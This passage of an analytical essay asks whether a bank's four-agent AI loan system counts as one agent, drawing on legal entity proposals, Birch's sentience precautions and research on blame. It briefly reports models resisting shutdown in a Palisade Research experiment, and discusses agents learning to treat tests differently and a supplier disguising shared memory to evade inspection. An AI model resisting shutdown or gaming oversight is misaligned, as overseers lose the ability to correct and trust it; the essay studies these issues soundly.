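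A penalty deters only if it affects the goals of whoever did the harm. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to what Betty did, and the law has to treat the pair as one agent and punish both. For deterrence, whether the twins count as one agent or two depends on how their goals are connected, not the number of bodies.

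Those goals are hard to discover in AI systems. Behaviour is an uncertain guide, because two copies can act alike while pursuing different goals. Seventeen copies might all want the user to have a faster connection, or each might want to be the one that provides it, which would make them rivals. Copies can carry over only the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or its instructions and memory too. Some agents exist for only minutes, while one that lasts for years may have all its parts replaced.

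Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which some models resisted being shut down. These models resisted more when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. The evidence is weak because the added text also made the shutdown sound more final, which alone could explain the difference.

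Instead of trying to read goals off the software, they propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". It would work as follows:

- Humans own the A-corp, and a public registry records who they are. The A-corp can hold property, make contracts and be sued.
- An AI manager receives a secret digital key that lets it act for the A-corp. It can issue limited permissions to other AI systems, for instance to inspect network settings without changing them, or to spend up to $100.
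- Anyone who deals with these systems can check their permissions against the registry. An action with valid credentials is the A-corp's own action, and the A-corp can't escape liability by blaming a subordinate.
- If the A-corp causes harm, it pays from its own assets. Its owners normally lose no more than their stake, but courts can go after their personal assets in cases such as fraud or underfunding.

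This gives thin identity directly, because every credential can be traced to an owner. Thick identity is supposed to develop over time. An AI manager needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it has a reason to give broad permissions only to systems that share those goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will waste their assets and fail, and those that survive will tend to behave like single agents.

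That last step is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet. It assumes that AI managers will look after resources competently and that badly organised A-corps will fail before they do serious harm. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, partly because someone injured by a stranger's AI system never had the chance to ask for its credentials. They think the law should eventually make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public.

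In the loan system, the number of A-corps could differ from a tester's count of agents. If the bank set up one A-corp and its manager gave permissions to all four agents, an applicant would face one legal actor. If the four suppliers each ran an A-corp, the applicant would face four, even if the software worked the same way. The tester would have to run the agents together in both cases. Having four A-corps could also be a problem, as the example of the twins suggests, because if the group pursued a common goal, a fine on the negotiator's A-corp might leave the other three free to continue the steering by another route.

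However, Arbel and colleagues do not want the counts to diverge. They suggest that developers could train and evaluate whole A-corps, so that the unit that passes the tests is also the one that pays for harm. Someone who thinks the count depends on the purpose can welcome this. If separate counts cause trouble, people can sometimes redesign institutions so that one count serves several purposes.

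### Whether this changes the subject

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept does not solve the problem people had with the old one. The bank wanted to know whether the loan system is one agent, and telling it that the system is one unit for testing seems to answer a different question.

Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise, so nothing is lost if they disappear when the language improves. That reply may not work here, since List's question about what best explains a group's behaviour seems clear enough. Haslanger replies more modestly that ordinary concepts are vague, which leaves room to reshape them, and that a revised concept can keep the old word if it still helps to organise or explain the main things people used the word for. Cappelen denies that keeping a concept's function is what keeps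 the topic the same, because the function may be what people want to change. He thinks continuity comes from the history that connects earlier and later uses, and depends partly on the interests of whoever is interpreting them. His standard gives the bank no simple way to tell whether it has changed the subject.

By Haslanger's standard, there are good grounds for using the word "agent" for the predictive concept, because people have long used it to explain goal-directed behaviour. The grounds are weaker for the testing concept. Two cleaning products can be harmless separately and give off a poisonous gas when mixed, so they need testing together, but nobody would call the mixture an agent. A tester could say "test unit" instead, and a court could say "responsible party". A drawback of this reply is that it removes much of the disagreement with the single test, whose defenders never said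 that only agents need testing together. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether there is one correct way to ascribe goals.

### Who chooses the purpose

The bank could still exploit a choice of concepts by giving the tester one count of agents and the court another. But the proceeding determines the purpose, not the bank. A safety test exists to find dangerous behaviour, whatever the bank wants. Haslanger speaks of legitimate purposes, and holds that whether a theorist may take over an ordinary word depends partly on whether the goals are acceptable and what effects the change will have. Avoiding liability would not be an acceptable goal.

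A regulator would have to fix the purpose in advance, as EU law does when it counts AI systems to classify them. This would still leave some room to choose between counts, because one proceeding can involve more than one purpose. A court deciding whether the bank was careless may have to ask whether the bank tested the system properly. For that step, the court should use the tester's count, even though it goes on to treat the bank and the suppliers as separate parties.

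### When the answers conflict

Suppose an analyst who wants to predict what the loan system will do concludes that the system as a whole aims to sell expensive loans. Company D then uses this finding as an excuse, telling the court that the system had this aim and that the company's own negotiator only closed the deals it was given.

The two counts do not contradict each other, because a group agent can consist of agents. Being an agent is also not enough to make something responsible, as List and *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) agree. Company D argues from the predictive sense of "agent" to a conclusion that requires the sense relevant to blame. Hempel's principles similarly conflated two senses of "confirm".

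The analyst's finding may still be relevant evidence, though it won't necessarily help the companies. If the steering arose from the combination of the four agents, the court has a reason to look at the bank, which combined them. If a simple model could have predicted the steering before launch, the bank will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

Some conflicts are harder to resolve because they are about what to do. The tester may want all four agents withdrawn until they pass a joint test, while the analyst expects that replacing the negotiator would be enough. The bank can't follow both recommendations, and it can't decide which should take priority just by knowing that each is right for its own purpose. People may also read a word without knowing the purpose for which it was defined. A safety report that calls the loan system "an agent that seeks profit" may define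 "agent" carefully on its first page, but a juror who reads only the headline will probably understand the word in its ordinary sense. Cappelen's doubts about control apply fully here, and they give testers a practical reason to use a different word.

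## The view that doubtful cases should be treated as agents as a precaution

The bank may have to decide whether to launch the loan system before anyone knows whether the four agents form a group agent. On the precautionary view, if there is a serious possibility that they do, the bank should plan its safeguards as though they did.

A detailed model for this approach comes from the debate about which beings can suffer. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, calls a being sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. The book opens with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who was 26 when an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, and nobody told her why she had a feeding tube. After she recovered, she wrote that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

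Birch argues that policy should err on the side of caution when it is unclear whether a being is sentient. Treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing tends to do it terrible harm, whereas treating a non-sentient being as sentient may waste time and money, but the damage is often smaller and easier to control. He does not derive this view from a general precautionary principle, and he doubts that any such principle is true. His case for caution about crabs therefore does not automatically support caution about AI collectives, which needs its own argument.

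### From disagreement to candidates

Scientists disagree about what sentience requires, and Birch doesn't expect research to end the disagreement. He looks for agreement about which views policymakers must take seriously. He calls the range of views that respond to evidence and argument the zone of reasonable disagreement. He identifies five such positions on the role of the brain. They range from the view that sentience needs mechanisms only primates have to the view that it needs only the midbrain or something that does a similar job, such as the central complex in an insect's brain.

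Some theories fall outside this range because the evidence is against them. One example is the theory that consciousness resides in the cerebellum. People born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally, even though the cerebellum normally has 69 billion neurons and the cortex only 16 billion. Other claims are excluded because no evidence supports them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch imagines someone who warns that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain on Tuesdays but is fine on Wednesdays. Nobody can prove that bacteria feel nothing, but there is no reason to treat Tuesdays differently.

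A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence about it implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore when making policy, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions. Sentience does not have to be likely, but it is not enough that nobody can rule it out, because at present that is true of almost everything.

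Birch calls a being an investigation priority if it does not meet this standard but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and if human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. He includes spiders, nematode worms and large language models. The right response is to gather evidence quickly instead of guessing at what might help.

On Birch's account, anyone who puts a sentience candidate at risk of suffering without considering precautions is negligent or reckless. A cook who doubts that crabs feel pain still has to find out why some scientists think they might, and consider stunning them before boiling them. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) describes the approach as replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with the question of whether it is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. People who hold rival theories can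 often agree on the answer to the second question.

### Choosing a precaution

"Err on the side of caution" can describe anything from a small gesture to a ruinously expensive programme. Birch therefore requires precautions to be proportionate, and suggests four tests:

- Permissibility in principle: the measure must be compatible with people's shared values, including the human rights that no emergency can suspend.
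- Adequacy: it must bring the risk down to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, reduce it as much as any permissible measure would.
- Reasonable necessity: it must not impose harms or costs beyond those needed for adequacy. In 2018 the European Union banned three pesticides that researchers had linked to the collapse of bee colonies. A ban on all synthetic pesticides would have gone further than that particular threat seemed to require.
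- Consistency: it must fit with the way people handle comparable risks, and it must not create a new risk so serious that it would justify undoing the measure.

Experts can estimate how far a measure reduces a risk, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on values. In March 2020, scientific advisers urged the British government to close schools. Their advice contained an unstated judgement that avoiding a shortage of intensive-care beds was worth the harm to children. Birch objects that a small group made this judgement for the whole country, without a democratic process to examine it. He does not claim that the advisers were wrong.

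Birch would give such judgements to citizens' panels. Each panel would be a random sample of people, ideally at least 150, who deliberate in groups of 10 to 25. Experts would decide whether a being is a sentience candidate, and would report what each option would achieve and how confident they are. The citizens would then apply the four tests one after another and vote. Whoever draws up the list of options could steer the result, so he wants the organisers to publish the list in advance and let outsiders add to it.

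### Octopuses, crabs and a change in British law

Part of this approach has already influenced legislation. After leaving the European Union, the United Kingdom planned a law requiring ministers to consider how their decisions affect animal welfare. The first draft covered only vertebrates. The government asked a team led by Birch at the London School of Economics to review the evidence on two groups of invertebrates, cephalopod molluscs (such as octopuses and squid) and decapod crustaceans (such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps).

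*Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* draws on more than 300 studies and applies eight criteria. Four concern the nervous system. The animal should have receptors for harmful stimuli, brain regions that combine information from several senses, and pathways connecting the two, and painkillers or its own body chemistry should change how it responds to harm. The other four concern behaviour. The animal should weigh harm against reward, protect injuries flexibly, learn about harm in ways beyond the simplest conditioning, and value painkillers when injured. The review assigns one of six confidence levels to each criterion. Low confidence means that the evidence is thin or mixed, not that the animal probably fails the criterion.

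In one of the experiments, Robyn Crook gave pygmy octopuses a choice of three chambers with different patterns on the walls. Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid in the chamber they had at first preferred, and gave them a local anaesthetic in another. They came to avoid the first chamber and prefer the other. They also scraped at the skin where the acid had gone in, and stopped once the anaesthetic took effect. The change in preference suggests that some central process was evaluating each place in light of past experience, because a mere association between the wall pattern and the acid should have made the pattern set off the scraping instead. Each group had only seven or eight animals.

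Two later papers, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* and *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, grade the evidence as follows.

| Animals | Criteria satisfied with high or very high confidence | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses and cuttlefish | 6 of 8 | Strong |
| True crabs | 5 of 8 | Strong |
| Squid | 5 of 8 | Substantial |
| Astacid lobsters and crayfish | 3 of 8 | Substantial |
| Nautiluses | 1 of 8 | Sentience unknown |

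These grades involve judgement. True crabs and squid both scored five, but crabs were graded "strong" and squid only "substantial". Octopuses met at least seven criteria in the original review, which amounted to "very strong" evidence, according to a passage quoted by the news site Refractor. The scores also depend on how much scientists have studied an animal. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* reports that the reviewers found no clear evidence that any group failed any criterion, and that every gap came from a lack of evidence.

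Birch considers one suborder of decapods, which includes the most commonly farmed shrimps, to be an investigation priority and not a sentience candidate. His team still recommended including all decapods, because officials would have struggled to apply a law that divided them along an obscure taxonomic boundary. In November 2021, LSE (2021) announced that the government would extend the bill to decapods and cephalopods, and Birch reports that the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers them. The advice went from experts to ministers, so the episode provides little evidence about how well citizens' panels would work.

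### Fast-changing systems that can imitate the signs

AI systems, unlike octopuses, will change considerably in the next ten years, so Birch proposes a run-ahead principle. Under this principle, rules on potentially sentient AI should always go further than current technology would justify, to allow for credible future developments. He leaves open how much further. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. Birch thinks the proposal deserves debate but doubts that anyone can draw its limits well. A ban limited to research with a clear path to sentience would miss language models, while one that included them would cover almost the whole industry. He leans towards licences that commit companies to a code of practice and to openness about their work.

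AI systems also present what Birch calls the gaming problem. When he looked for investment funds that excluded fossil-fuel companies, he found large oil companies among their main holdings. The companies had learned to meet the funds' criteria without giving up oil. Similarly, a language model learns from human writing about feelings, so it can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. An octopus has no information about what people find convincing, so its behaviour is better evidence. Birch concludes that researchers should discount any sign of feeling that a system may have learned to imitate, and look for the underlying computations instead. When he wrote the book, there was no reliable way to find them.

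### What would make a collective a candidate for agency

Birch's framework is about sentience, and he did not propose the following adaptation to agency. An AI collective could count as an agency candidate if the evidence implied a realistic possibility that it is a group agent, ignoring that possibility would be irresponsible, and the evidence were rich enough to design and assess safeguards. It would be an investigation priority if the evidence fell short but tests could plausibly supply what was missing, and the collective had enough influence over people's lives for it to matter whether it is a group agent.

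Some of the criteria for animals have rough counterparts in collectives.

| Criterion for animals | Possible counterpart in a collective | What the bank knows about the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Brain regions that combine information from several senses | A hub or memory that combines information from all the members | It has both |
| Flexible protection of injuries | Restoring a disrupted pattern by another route | The steering returned after a memory wipe, but not after the bank replaced the negotiator |
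| Weighing harm against reward | Giving up one benefit to gain a larger one for the group | Not tested |
| Learning new ways to avoid harm | Learning new ways round an obstacle such as a fee cap | Not tested |

When the bank had noticed only the steering, the system was at most an investigation priority. The result of the memory wipe strengthens the case for calling it a candidate, though the negotiator's replacement weakens that case because a single component may have been sustaining the pattern. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about the system's status, as they might about a little-studied shrimp's. But the bank can run the missing tests itself, and these could produce evidence against agency as well as for it. The animal reviewers never clearly found evidence against sentience.

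Behaviour is also better evidence of agency than of sentience. Birch gives weight to experiments in which hermit crabs trade off electric shocks against the quality of their shells. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, object that a chess program can weigh the loss of a bishop against a stronger position without being conscious. This is a good objection to inferring sentience but not to inferring agency, because a program that weighs losses against gains in order to win has much of what an agent needs.

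Gaming is also a different problem for group agency than for sentience. A robot that imitates a grimace may feel nothing, but a group that reliably found a way round every obstacle to selling expensive loans would really be pursuing that goal. The bigger danger is that a group agent will look like a loose collection. A supplier that wanted to avoid safeguards could replace the shared memory with four separate files and have the orchestrator copy every entry between them. The group would work as before, but an inspector with a checklist would find no shared memory. The bank should therefore judge the group by what it does when someone interferes with it. How the agents describe themselves is not reliable evidence either, since a language model can write "we" or "I" whether or not the group is one agent.

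The run-ahead principle carries over more easily. Riedl found that new prompts can make a group more coordinated, so the bank should prepare for what the loan system could become after its suppliers' next updates. For instance, it is probably easier to write a way of stopping all four agents into the four contracts before launch than to negotiate one after something goes wrong.

### Safeguards for the loan system

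Suppose the bank decides that the loan system is an agency candidate. It could test the four agents together before launch, log every message or record passed between them, and set up a way to stop all four at once. These example measures are not Birch's, but his four tests are useful for examining them.

None of the measures seems wrong in principle, but the logs would contain applicants' financial details, so the bank would have to limit who can read them.

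Adequacy is harder, because a short joint test could miss a slow drift. Much then depends on how often staff review the logs. With monthly reviews, up to 10,000 applications could go through before anyone notices a change, whereas weekly reviews would reduce this to about 2,300. Stopping the agents at that point would protect later applicants but not help those who had already signed.

A ban on all lending by groups of agents would almost certainly go beyond what is reasonably necessary. The bank should also consider less restrictive options, such as having an employee approve every expensive loan to an applicant with weak credit. Consistency requires the bank to consider the harm its safeguards might cause. A sudden stop could strand someone who needs money for rent that day, so the bank would need staff or simpler software to take over.

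A sceptic could point out that all three safeguards make sense even if the group is not an agent. Factories have emergency stops for machines that nobody thinks have goals. Calling the system an agency candidate is useful only if it leads the bank to do something it would not do for an ordinary faulty product.

Treating the group as an agent as a precaution does change some details of oversight. If the group may be pursuing a goal, the bank should be able to send the stop command without going through the orchestrator. It should keep test cases out of the shared memory so that the agents cannot learn to handle them differently. After capping the fee on one loan, it should check whether the steering reappears in another product before it considers the problem solved. These steps take little money or effort, and the bank would regret leaving them out if the group turned out to be an agent.

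The bank could apply the tests even though it is not a government, since Birch suggests that smaller organisations can do so in small panels that include ordinary citizens. A panel on the loan system could include people with weak credit. Unlike an octopus, which depends on others to represent it, they can say for themselves which risks they would accept.

### Whom the precaution protects

Treating a doubtful case as an agent is a precaution meant to protect people from it, whereas treating a doubtful case as sentient is meant to protect the candidate itself. If a crab feels nothing, boiling it alive causes it no suffering, so the case for stunning it first depends on the possibility that it is sentient. But an applicant with a ruinous loan is worse off whether or not a group agent was behind it. The bank can therefore act against the harm without first settling whether there is a group agent,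 a question that matters mainly for predicting which measures will work.

The moral basis also differs. Birch builds on a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, which he finds in every reasonable ethical outlook. A defender of precaution about agency needs a different duty, perhaps one not to expose people to serious risks without taking reasonable care. That duty is probably at least as widely accepted, but it doesn't establish that missing a group agent is generally worse than treating a group as an agent when it isn't one. Which error is worse depends on the expected harm in each use. Wrongly treating a group as an agent can also give the companies something else to blame, a harm with no obvious parallel in the case of crabs.

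Another difficulty is that precaution seems to assume there is a fact that people might get wrong. If the loan system is an absolute borderline case, there is no fact about whether it is one agent, so the bank has nothing to be cautious about. Birch faces a similar problem, because some materialists suspect that the word "sentience" refers loosely to several things. He replies that they can still use his framework until someone develops a better concept. The same reply is fairly convincing for agency, because the safeguards respond to specific abilities, such as restoring a pattern by a new route. The bank can test for those abilities even if nothing settles whether they amount to agency.

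### When caution points both ways

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that a call for caution is not enough to decide what to do. Suppose there is some evidence that fish feel pain when caught. Someone who most wants to avoid hurting fish will restrict fishing now, while someone who most wants to protect the livelihoods and liberty of people who fish will allow it until the evidence is stronger. Both are cautious, but about different harms. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong see no reason why caution about possibly sentient beings should always take priority over caution about restricting freedom.

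The bank could face the same problem. Suppose that 9,000 of its 10,000 monthly applicants get cheaper loans from the system than they would from human staff, while the other 1,000 have weak credit and may be steered into bad loans. Withdrawing the system would protect the 1,000 from that risk but make loans more expensive for the 9,000, so treating the system as an agent "to be safe" does not settle whether the bank should keep it.

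Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also question whether Birch needs a special principle. Giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is ordinary good sense, because the expected loss is 10. A precautionary person would also give up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, although the expected loss is only 5. They find it unclear whether Birch favours this stricter kind of caution, and point out that Bainbridge's case doesn't require it. Giving her a sedative would have been a small burden compared with the suffering it might have prevented. Logging hand-offs in the loan system is similarly a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Only measures that sacrifice a lot, such as withdrawing a useful system on slight evidence, would need a stricter principle to justify them.

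The journal *Animal Sentience* lists 21 commentaries from 2026 on Birch's summary of his book, but no reply from him. In one commentary, Zuradzki asks Birch to justify the priority on avoiding under-attribution separately for each domain, and to distinguish between forms of risk aversion that lead to different policies. If the priority needs a separate defence for fetuses, insects and AI, then anyone who applies it to agency has to defend it there too.

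Birch accepted in his book, before these criticisms appeared, that precautions can conflict. His test of consistency covers such cases, and he again uses school closures as his example. Some critics argued that keeping schools open was the precautionary course, because closing them put children at risk of isolation, abuse and lost learning. Birch advises looking for a response proportionate to both risks and, if there is none, making a value judgement about which is worse. For the bank, such a response might be to move the 1,000 applicants with weak credit to human staff while the system continues to serve the rest.

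This answer depends heavily on proportionality, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider underdeveloped. They also expect citizens' panels to favour human interests and established customs, whatever the evidence about other beings. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has a 10% chance of being sentient to one-millionth of the human degree, a panel that weighted species accordingly would have roughly a hundred representatives for insects for every one for humans, which no real panel would have. They doubt that ordinary citizens could master the technical disputes, or that enough panels could meet often enough. But they also find the obvious alternatives unappealing, such as leaving the decision to politicians or scientists. In the loan case, the bias towards humans matters less because all the applicants are human, but a panel might still give too little weight to a minority with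 weak credit.

In another commentary, Lakhany argues that Birch cannot both remain neutral between theories of consciousness and give useful guidance. Birch counts the hypothesis that all living things are conscious as reasonable, yet his criteria exclude plants and single-celled organisms. All life would qualify if he admitted every being that some reasonable theory includes, but requiring particular kinds of scientific evidence already favours some theories over others. The book's answer is that someone can believe that all life is conscious and still admit that the idea is, for now, too speculative to guide policy. Briffa and Sneddon (2026) also think that conceptual problems remain, but find the book's case for continued research compelling.

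A precautionary approach to agency faces the same dilemma, because a completely neutral standard could count even a stone as an agent, while a stricter one has to favour some accounts of agency over others. Birch's team dealt with this in the animal review by choosing criteria that would raise the probability of sentience on several theories. The bank could do the same by looking for behaviour that adjusts to new circumstances in pursuit of a goal. Pettit gives weight to such behaviour, and so do Jørgensen and colleagues, although they disagree with him about much else. The bank would still have to decide how much of this behaviour justifies each safeguard.

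## The view that calling the group an agent hides the people responsible

A borrower with a ruinous loan could ask the bank why the terms were so bad. If the bank replied that its lending agent had learned to favour expensive loans, that might be accurate, but it wouldn't tell her what anyone at the bank had done. People who refuse to call the loan system an agent worry about such replies because they think the label moves blame from those who built, bought and ran the system to something that cannot bear it.

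The four agents have no money and no job to lose, and if they get the blame, nobody at the bank has to change anything. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that responsibility requires intention, moral understanding and the ability to repair harm. They think AI systems lack all three, so treating a system as responsible absolves its designers and the institutions that use it. Whether AI agents have intentions is disputed, but the argument holds either way because the agents can't repair harm.

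The worry is greater for a group than for a single program. If one supplier's program goes wrong, it is fairly clear whom to ask. But if harm arises from the interaction of four companies' products, each company can say that its own product worked, and they can all blame "the agent". Those who think the label should depend on the purpose would let analysts call the group an agent but would not allow the term in court. Opponents of the label doubt that its use would remain limited to analysts' reports.

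### Agency laundering

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a wrong in which someone obscures their own moral responsibility by letting a technology or process appear to have acted. They compare it to money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal income with legal income so that nobody can see where the illegal money came from.

Their first example, which involves no technology, is the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do so. To avoid her colleagues' anger, she hands the decision to a committee of people who she knows want the same thing. When the subject's supporters complain, she tells them the committee made the decision.

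According to Rubel and colleagues, a person or organisation launders its agency when it meets five conditions:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It ensures that something else (a process, a person or an entity) plays a causal part in that area.
3. It ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what that other thing does. It may do so openly or by implication.
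4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the results itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is morally responsible.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Another head of department might also want the subject gone and expect any committee to agree, but set one up because she believes departments should govern themselves. She is not laundering, because all she did was set up the committee, and she can explain why. On this account, a responsible person is someone from whom others can fairly demand reasons, and laundering is wrong because it blocks that demand.

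Rubel and colleagues then apply the definition to four cases that involve software. They conclude that a school district in Houston laundered its agency and that a court in Wisconsin did not. In 2012 the Houston district set out to dismiss its least effective teachers. It used a commercial program to rate them from their students' test results, and in the first three years it dismissed between 20% and 25% of those rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores because the program was proprietary. The district would not correct individual mistakes because that meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's score. A court agreed with the teachers that the district had violated their right to due process.

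In the Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. A program called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him in the maximum range. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had independent reasons for it. It also barred courts from using such ratings to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

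| Condition | Houston school district | Loomis's trial court |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible for the area | It hires and dismisses teachers | It sentences offenders |
| 2. Gives something else a causal part | It based dismissals on the ratings | The judge took the risk score into account |
| 3. Ascribes morally relevant qualities to it | It said that the program reliably measured students' progress | Using the score implied that it was reliable and fair |
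| 4. Obscures its own part | It drew attention away from its choice to dismiss teachers over results they may have barely influenced | Doubtful, since the judge also cited Loomis's conduct and history |
| 5. Fails to account for the result | It told teachers they were ineffective, which the ratings did not establish | Not met, because the judge had to give reasons independent of the score |

The bank would meet the first two conditions as soon as it let the loan system make offers to customers. It would meet the third if it advertised the system as finding the right loan for everyone. Meeting the last two would depend on what the bank said after the steering was discovered. If the bank said only that the system had developed a preference of its own, it would leave out its own decisions to combine four companies' products, to launch them without testing them together and to tell the orchestrator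 to complete applications.

The five conditions can all be met even when the description of the group is true. The committee in the first example did vote, and on some accounts of group agency it might count as an agent, but the head of department was still hiding behind it. Opponents of the label can therefore accept that the loan system is a group agent and still object to calling it one.

However, the definition doesn't support a complete ban on the word "agent." The bank would not be laundering if it said, "Our lending agent steered people with weak credit towards expensive loans, and we launched it without a joint test because we were in a hurry."

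### Laundering without intent

The head of department knew what she was doing, but *The Algorithm Decides* (Johnston, 2023) argues that organisations can also launder their agency by accident, when they describe software in human terms to make it easier to understand. A member of the bank's staff might tell the applicant that "the system looked at your history and decided this loan would suit you". The explanation is friendly and simple, but it leaves the applicant with no human decision to challenge. If the staff member instead said that the bank had told the software to complete as many applications as possible, and that the software offered this loan because people with similar credit had accepted it, the applicant could object to the bank's instruction.

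Johnston thinks explanations can help people find out who is responsible, but only if they don't launder agency in this way. Rubel and colleagues' definition seems to cover accidental cases, since it has no condition about motive. Facebook's algorithms had generated advertising categories from users' profiles, including anti-Semitic ones. Rubel and colleagues also count this as a case of Facebook laundering its agency, although they accept that the company did not intend or expect advertisers to use its system that way.

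Describing AI systems in human terms can cause trouble before any harm occurs. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that a contract for a system that can "see an apple" is less useful than one that specifies the image conditions, the required performance and the tolerated error. Similarly, a contract that requires the loan system to "treat customers fairly" gives the bank little to enforce. A limit on the share of applicants who qualify for a cheaper loan but receive the expensive one would be easier to enforce.

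### When blame lands on the nearest person

Looking for a human to blame can also lead to blaming the wrong one. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame despite having little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. Many accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes.

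The bank could create a moral crumple zone by having an employee approve every expensive loan to an applicant with weak credit. If there were 1,000 such loans a month, one employee working eight hours a day for 21 days would have about ten minutes for each. The employee would sign every one of these loans, but would see only individual applications, not the pattern across them, and could not change the orchestrator's instructions. Refusing to call the group an agent would not prevent this. People who want to blame humans also have to ask which humans had enough information and control to have acted differently.

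### Whether the description changes whom people blame

If calling software an agent hides the people responsible, people who read such a description should blame the company less. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested this with 122 students. All read about "Dr. A.I.", a program that recommended a dangerous cure for the common cold. In one version, the program "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" the program. The students then rated how responsible the program, the patients and the company were on a scale from 1 to 100.

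On average, students gave the company 72 points for responsibility when the wording presented the program as an agent and 69 when it presented it as a tool, a small difference in the opposite direction from the prediction. Petersen and Almor considered averages uninformative because the ratings were so unevenly distributed. They used a statistical model that took account of experience with AI, and found that the agent wording lowered ratings of the company's responsibility (*p* = 0.036). But the effect varied with experience, and the main figure for wording in such a model applies to people at one reference level of experience, so it does not show that the wording lowered everyone's ratings. Both versions also ended with families preparing to sue the company, which may have reminded all the students whom to hold responsible.

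Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports three studies of what happens when people think of an AI system as having a mind. The first measured how much of a mind people saw in the AI in stories based on real incidents. The other two gave some participants a human-like description of the AI. One story, for example, described the program that decided who would get a vaccine first as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog.

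| Study | Participants | How they assigned blame | Blame for the AI | Blame for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | Shares adding up to 100% | 3.8 points higher for each extra point of perceived mind on a 7-point scale | 3.0 points lower |
| 2 | 163 | A separate rating from 1 to 7 for each party | 0.66 points higher with the human-like description | No significant change |
| 3 | 101 | Shares adding up to 100% | Higher with the human-like description (*d* = 0.35) | Lower (*d* = −0.34) |

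The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of the answers. A value of about a third is fairly small. In the third study, the results for both the AI and the company were significant only on a one-sided test, which tests for a difference in just the predicted direction.

The company's blame fell only in the two studies in which the shares had to add up to 100%, so that blaming the AI more meant blaming someone else less. When participants could assign each party any amount of blame, they blamed the AI more without blaming the company less. Joo advises caution for this reason, and adds that the company still received more blame than the AI even where the company's share fell. Outside the studies, public anger has no fixed total, and although compensation does, a court cannot order software to pay part of it.

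In Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), about 160 participants each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacked bank accounts, then rated the user's and the AI's blame separately from 0 to 100. The stories differed in what the AI did as well as in how they described it.

| The user's instruction | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
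|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Make money, by means the AI chooses | 50 | 74 |
| No such instruction: the AI chose both the goal and the means | 49 | 73 |

This large shift may not be a mistake, because someone who orders a crime deserves more blame than someone who asks a program to make money. The experiment therefore can't show that the idea of an agent led people to excuse a guilty user. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as an important cause of the harm and the user as less of a cause than before, but they did not reduce the AI's role.

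Carro and Lagnado also came closest to testing a group, by dividing the AI into a language model and a component that carries out actions. Participants judged the acting component to be more of a cause than the language model. If people reacted to the loan system in the same way, they might focus on the negotiator, which deals with customers, and overlook the orchestrator's instructions. Treating the four as one agent would at least avoid that error. But none of these experiments tests whether people blame a company differently when a story describes several AI agents as one rather than separately, which is the comparison needed for the bank's case.

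Other research is mixed. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether the parties were humans or machines. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes a study in which marketing managers felt more responsible for an ethically questionable decision when AI was involved. Overall, there is reasonable evidence that human-like descriptions increase blame for AI, but only weak evidence that companies escape blame as a result.

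### The airline and its chatbot

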